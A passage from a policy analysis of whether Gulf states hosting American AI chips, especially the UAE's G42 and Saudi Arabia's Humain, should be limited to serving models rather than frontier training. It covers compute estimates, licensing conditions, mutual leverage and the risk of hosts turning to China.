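That doesn't mean G42 can read them. OpenAI doesn't say which data center runs its UAE service or which company operates that data center. G42's staff may have no access to the machines if Microsoft runs them in its own building, but might be able to open the servers if they are in a building that G42 runs.

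OpenAI's account of the service doesn't mention enclaves, and neither does Microsoft's account of its UAE operations. Either company could be using them without saying so. Microsoft's H100s and H200s can run enclaves, but its newer GB300s can't run a full one.

A developer that used enclaves in the UAE would have good reason to announce it, since customers worried about privacy would want to know. But no published American rule requires OpenAI to use them, and they wouldn't reliably stop a host with physical access. OpenAI may have decided that choosing a trustworthy operator was enough.

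### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia received the same 35,000-chip approval as the UAE in November 2025, but the July rule doesn't cover it. Humain had announced plans for 600,000 chips over three years. Just Security reports that Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly use them.

Humain apparently still needs a licence for each further purchase, so Commerce has more power over frontier training in Riyadh than in Abu Dhabi. Commerce could attach serving-only and enclave conditions to Humain's next licence. Humain might accept them, since before the war Saudi officials had begun to emphasise applications over training new models.

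Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel to ask for the same treatment as the UAE. If Commerce exempts Humain on the same terms as G42, it will lose the chance to attach such conditions.

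## Host demands for training capacity of their own

Under the split, a host state would supply land, power and often money, while American developers would keep the weights and the knowledge of how to train new models. Gulf governments want more than that. They already train models, and the UAE can now import enough chips to train much larger ones.

### What the hosts want

One aim is control over how models handle language and culture. Core42, G42's cloud company, supplies computing to MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. Core42's *Engineering the future of AI research at scale* argues that models for national use, such as Arabic ones, need training and storage that meet strict security rules, and that "complete sovereign control" keeps the university's discoveries in Emirati hands. An American developer could train a good Arabic model, but it would also decide how the model handles questions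 about religion or the ruling families.

The Gulf governments also want a supply that Washington can't cut off. A host that only serves American models depends on Washington for chips and on the developer for the key to those models. In late 2023 the Biden administration effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which halted or delayed major projects, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. American influence was evident again in November 2026, when President Trump threatened to tax American data centers abroad and, three days later, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after Trump intervened.

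Few people in the Gulf claim they could do without foreign technology. Eric Leandri runs Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company that helps governments run AI on their own machines. In The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, he says the Gulf "does not need to recreate the entire global technology ecosystem independently". He wants the Gulf to be a respected partner in that ecosystem.

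Income is another motive. Soliman (2026) explains in *AI, the Gulf, and the US* that Gulf governments expect oil to bring them less money and influence, and that the UAE wants to export computing. Part of that business would be training. In January 2026 Emirati officials presented Stargate UAE, the site OpenAI is developing with G42, as a platform for AI that other countries could "adapt, train, and build upon", according to Digital Watch's *Stargate UAE marks a bold $30bn leap in AI infrastructure*. A serving-only rule would prevent much of this work.

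Training models also builds skills. Core42 says plentiful computing helps MBZUAI attract professors and its students learn on the same systems as leading AI laboratories. Some other benefits don't depend on training. Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, expects AI to reduce the Gulf's reliance on low-skilled foreign workers, but a model served from an American enclave could do that too.

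The last aim is prestige. Soliman writes that the Gulf states want to be "developers and deployers of advanced technology" as well as investors and consumers. This aim is the hardest to satisfy without frontier training, because the prestige comes from being one of the few countries that can do it.

Other countries also want their own training capacity. CNAS reports that India has committed $1.24 billion to a national AI programme that includes buying 10,000 AI chips, and that in early 2025 it invited proposals for language models trained on Indian data. France agreed with the UAE in May 2025 to build a 1.4-gigawatt campus for every stage of AI development. France is not among the allies Egan would rely on for frontier training.

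### Models the hosts already train

| Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 180 billion |
| Falcon-H1 (2025) | Technology Innovation Institute | Up to 34 billion |
| Jais (2023) | G42, MBZUAI and the US chip company Cerebras | 13 billion in the first version |
| K2 Think (2025) | MBZUAI and G42 | 32 billion in the first version |
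| ALLaM (2025 version) | Humain, Saudi Arabia | 34 billion |

These models vary in how independent they are. MBZUAI and G42 made the first version of K2 Think by further training Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. ALLaM began as a Saudi government project that Humain later took over.

Core42 calls Jais the world's best Arabic model and says that K2, another MBZUAI model, matches frontier models at a fraction of their size. It offers no test scores for either claim, and it has a commercial interest in both because it sells computing.

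Training compute gives a better idea of scale. The Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8×10^24 operations at six operations per parameter per token. Training Grok 4 took about 130 times as many. Falcon 180B was a large model for 2023, but it doesn't show that anyone in the Gulf can manage a frontier training run today.

### What G42 could train on its share

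G42 would reportedly receive a fifth of the 500,000 Nvidia chips planned for the UAE each year, or 100,000 chips annually. CNAS reported that the imports would run through 2027.

Nvidia rates a GB300 at about 2.5×10^15 operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic, which developers often use for training. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, each chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, and 100,000 chips perform about 10^20. They would reach 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Framework's threshold for a controlled model, in about 12 days.

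The 100,000 figure comes only from a reported plan. In November 2025 Commerce approved up to 35,000 GB300s for G42, and since July 2026 there has been no cap. The table therefore also includes numbers of chips below and above 100,000. The last column assumes that the largest training runs have grown fivefold a year since Grok 4's release in July 2025, which would bring them to about 5×10^27 operations by the end of 2026. No developer has confirmed a run of that size.

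| G42's chips | 10^26 operations | Grok 4 (5×10^26) | Assumed frontier, end of 2026 (5×10^27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 (approved in 2025) | 33 days | 5.5 months | 4.5 years |
| 100,000 (one year's reported share) | 12 days | 58 days | 19 months |
| 300,000 (three years' reported share) | 4 days | 19 days | 6 months |

Training with 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve these times. The estimate for Grok 4 is also uncertain. CNAS quotes an earlier figure from Epoch AI of 6.4×10^26 operations, and a training run of that size would take 100,000 chips 74 days.

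With one year's share of 100,000 chips, G42 could repeat the largest known training run of 2025 in about two months, but it would struggle to keep up with the newest American models. It would also need good data and experienced researchers, and it couldn't rent out the chips while it was using them. The same chips could repeat the computation used to train Falcon 180B in less than 11 hours, so a shortage of chips would no longer limit the UAE's own models.

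A rule that covers only American developers would not affect any of this. The US government would have to restrict what G42 does with its own chips, and since July there has been no licence in which to set such restrictions.

### Must G42 become American?

Commerce can reconsider G42 and Core42's licence-free access if they don't "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. The Federal Register notice would then require them to apply for approval to keep it. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* says the access expires automatically unless the Bureau of Industry and Security gives notice otherwise.

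The rule doesn't specify what becoming a US company involves. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition and didn't know how seriously to take it. G42 might only have to incorporate in a US state, or it might have to sell a majority stake to an American company. It could also put its most sensitive operations under American control with a separate board.

G42 has not said which of these it would accept. In a statement to EnterpriseAM, it cited its existing American partners, shareholders and subsidiaries, promised to comply with all requirements and declined to discuss its corporate structure. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. But June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi is more likely to keep the current status than to restructure.

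EnterpriseAM suggests three possible reasons for the condition. Washington may want a way out if American technology reaches China, or something to trade for Emirati investment. It may also want a stake in G42, since the administration has already taken one in Intel and a "golden share", which carries special rights, in US Steel.

American ownership would be a disadvantage for G42 too. The company tells governments in the Middle East and Africa that they can use its computers while keeping legal and political control of their work. American police with a warrant can demand data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, said becoming American would "fatally compromise the core pitch" of G42's sovereign data centers.

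American ownership of G42 would help keep frontier training in the United States, because Congress could forbid the company to train frontier models in Abu Dhabi, just as it could forbid OpenAI. But the change of ownership might not affect who has access to the machines, in which case an enclave there would be no harder to attack than before.

If G42 remains an Emirati company and applies for new approval, the Commerce Department could ask it in return to promise to use its chips only for serving models, not for training them. This would be the department's best opportunity since July to get that promise, though it might have to offer G42 something in exchange for including chips the company already owns.

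### Who needs whom

Washington's main advantage is that the Gulf has no other comparable source of chips. EnterpriseAM reports that almost all of the UAE's access to chips comes through Nvidia, that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and that AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approvals. Humain is equally committed to Nvidia. In October 2026 it expanded their partnership with plans for an 84-megawatt project, and it hopes to have more than 6 gigawatts of data centers by 2034.

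Washington's leverage shrinks with every delivery. If the Commerce Department stopped shipments after G42 had received 100,000 chips, G42 couldn't easily expand or replace old machines, but it could keep training on the chips it had. Washington therefore gets the most from conditions it sets before the chips leave.

The Gulf's main advantage is money. Alexander estimates that Gulf sovereign wealth funds hold more than $5 trillion in assets. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and in February 2026 it co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic. MGX also joined Kuwait's sovereign fund and others in a $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers, one of the largest data center operators in the United States.

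These investments buy influence but probably not control. No Gulf investor owns 5 percent of Anthropic, the stake at which the company would have to name the investor in its prospectus. The Gulf also could not pay for the American build-out alone. Its total capital outflows in 2024 were $313 billion, less than half of the $650 billion that, when Alexander was writing, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. Losing Gulf money would hurt American companies, but the largest could continue without it.

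The UAE also has allies inside the United States. Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake own shares in G42, so both would lose if it ran short of chips. American military bases in the Gulf have become more important since the war with Iran began. A lawyer told EnterpriseAM that outsiders can't tell how the agreements between the US and the UAE are linked, so a dispute over training could spread to other parts of the relationship.

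Trump's proposed tax might unintentionally strengthen the hosts' position. The National reports that it could speed up home-grown development in the Gulf. If the tax led Amazon and OpenAI to build less in Abu Dhabi, G42 could hold a larger share of the campus, and so more capacity that no American developer controls.

### Offers short of frontier training

Washington could offer the hosts something else in exchange for giving up frontier training. Four offers seem realistic.

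| Offer | Aims it serves well | Aims it serves badly |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller training runs | Language, skills | Standing, income from renting out large clusters |
| Fine-tuning American models | Language | Security of supply, standing |
| Applications of American models | Income, some skills | Control, standing |
| Owning computing in the United States | Income | Security of supply |

Egan's proposal for "subfrontier" computing would allow smaller training runs. A limit on the size of each run would be hard to enforce at a site with 100,000 chips, because the site could perform 10^25 operations in a little over a day. A limit on the number of chips would be easier to check. About 3,200 GB300s running at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed would perform 10^26 operations in a year.

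A cluster that small could still repeat the computation for Falcon 180B in two weeks, so it would support good Arabic models and plenty of research. India plans to buy a similar number of chips. If all 10,000 were H100s, they would take nine or ten months to reach 10^26 operations. The UAE is unlikely to accept such a limit now, since Commerce has already approved 11 times as many GB300s for G42 alone. The offer makes more sense for countries that are just starting to build.

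**Fine-tuning an American model** would be a cheaper way for a host to get a model that handles local languages and laws well, but the two sides would have to agree on who keeps the adapted weights. If the weights stay in an enclave and the developer holds the key, the host has paid to improve a model that it can still lose access to. Giving the host the weights would also give it most of the American model.

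Open American models would avoid that problem, because the host could keep a copy whatever the US government later decided. K2 Think suggests that Gulf developers are willing to start from someone else's open model. It started from a Chinese one, which no American export rule could have prevented.

CNAS recommends that the US government support useful applications of AI, such as drug discovery, health care and farming, partly to reduce other countries' demand for frontier computing of their own. Egan thinks American developers neglect this work because specialised products built on one model quickly become obsolete when the next comes out. She also suggests giving credits for American AI to universities, governments and charities in partner countries.

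Saudi Arabia might be receptive. About two-thirds of its people are under 30, and the officials Egan's team spoke to cared as much about start-ups and training young workers as about computing. The UAE is a harder case because Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, reportedly expects AI to replace human labour and transform national security. If he does, he is unlikely to give up frontier models in exchange for better farming software.

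Companies from a host country can own computing in the United States, as Core42 already does. EnterpriseAM reports that Core42 raised $550 million from HSBC in June 2026, is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. Damac, a Dubai property developer, has promised at least $20 billion for American data centers.

G42 and its partners trained the first Jais model on a Cerebras supercomputer in California. Core42's New York and Minneapolis sites could hold about 28,000 GB300s, based on Just Security's estimate of 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts. That many chips could perform 10^26 operations in around six weeks.

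This arrangement would keep the chips within reach of American courts and inspectors. The model could still leave, because G42 could train it in New York and send the weights to Abu Dhabi, and the Commerce Department deleted its export control on frontier weights in November. The arrangement may be attractive as an investment, but it would do little to secure supply for a host that fears dependence on the United States, because the US government could close the site.

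A combination of offers might work better than any single one. A host could have a modest cluster at home for its own language models, open weights that nobody can withdraw, and a share in larger American sites. This would meet most of the practical aims, but the host would still be outside the small group of countries that train frontier models, and joining that group may be the purpose of the UAE's programme.

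### Would a refusal send hosts to China?

Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, reports that Microsoft and Nvidia used this argument against the Biden administration's chip rules, warning that the rules would make allies turn to China for what they needed.

There is some evidence that host countries could turn to Chinese suppliers. ECFR reports that after the 2023 US export controls, Chinese companies offered the Gulf AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. Saudi Arabia signed agreements with several Chinese technology firms in September 2025, including one with Tsinghua Unigroup on semiconductors and AI, and Alibaba opened its second Dubai data center that October. According to CNAS, many countries accepted Chinese telecommunications equipment they considered inferior because the alternatives cost too much or were too hard to obtain.

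The case is somewhat weaker because the Alibaba and Saudi deals came months after Trump had agreed to send the Gulf more chips, so an American refusal can't be the whole explanation. ECFR itself concludes that Gulf states don't intend to cut their technological ties with China permanently, and that they want to be a neutral place where rival powers can all do business, including by training models. If so, they will deal with China whether or not Washington lets them train models.

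However, China may still not have the chips to take America's place. In July 2025, Egan cited estimates that China was at least four years behind the United States in hardware. Those estimates are now more than a year old. Egan also warned that Washington might have to reassess its export policies if China caught up.

The UAE's behaviour also suggests that it will make concessions and tolerate delays to get American chips. G42 gave up its Chinese partnerships and equipment to win American approval. Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (2026) quotes Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress saying in early May 2026 that G42 had received none of the chips promised a year earlier. G42 kept waiting rather than moving to Huawei.

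That commitment has limits. CNAS notes that G42's Chinese investments reportedly went to another fund that Sheikh Tahnoon controls, and two of Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds still invest in China. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) quotes the UAE's ambassador as saying "We are not hedging", but this is weak evidence because an ambassador would be expected to say so regardless.

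China might not be a more dependable supplier, because a host that switched would still depend on a foreign government's permission. In October 2026, Beijing published draft rules that would give it more oversight of technology transfers and licensing abroad, according to *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (Cabral, 2026).

The evidence suggests that refusing frontier training wouldn't soon push the Gulf onto Chinese chips, as long as Washington kept supplying chips for serving and smaller training runs. The wait from 2023 to 2026 was a harsher test, because G42 could get hardly any advanced chips for any purpose. A refusal is more likely to increase the use of Chinese models on American chips. Gulf developers already know how to build on those models, and Washington has little power to stop them.

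Saudi Arabia would be the first real test of a condition against training, because Humain still needs a licence. The UAE received its chips without any such public condition, so the Saudi government might refuse terms that it would have accepted if they had applied to both countries.
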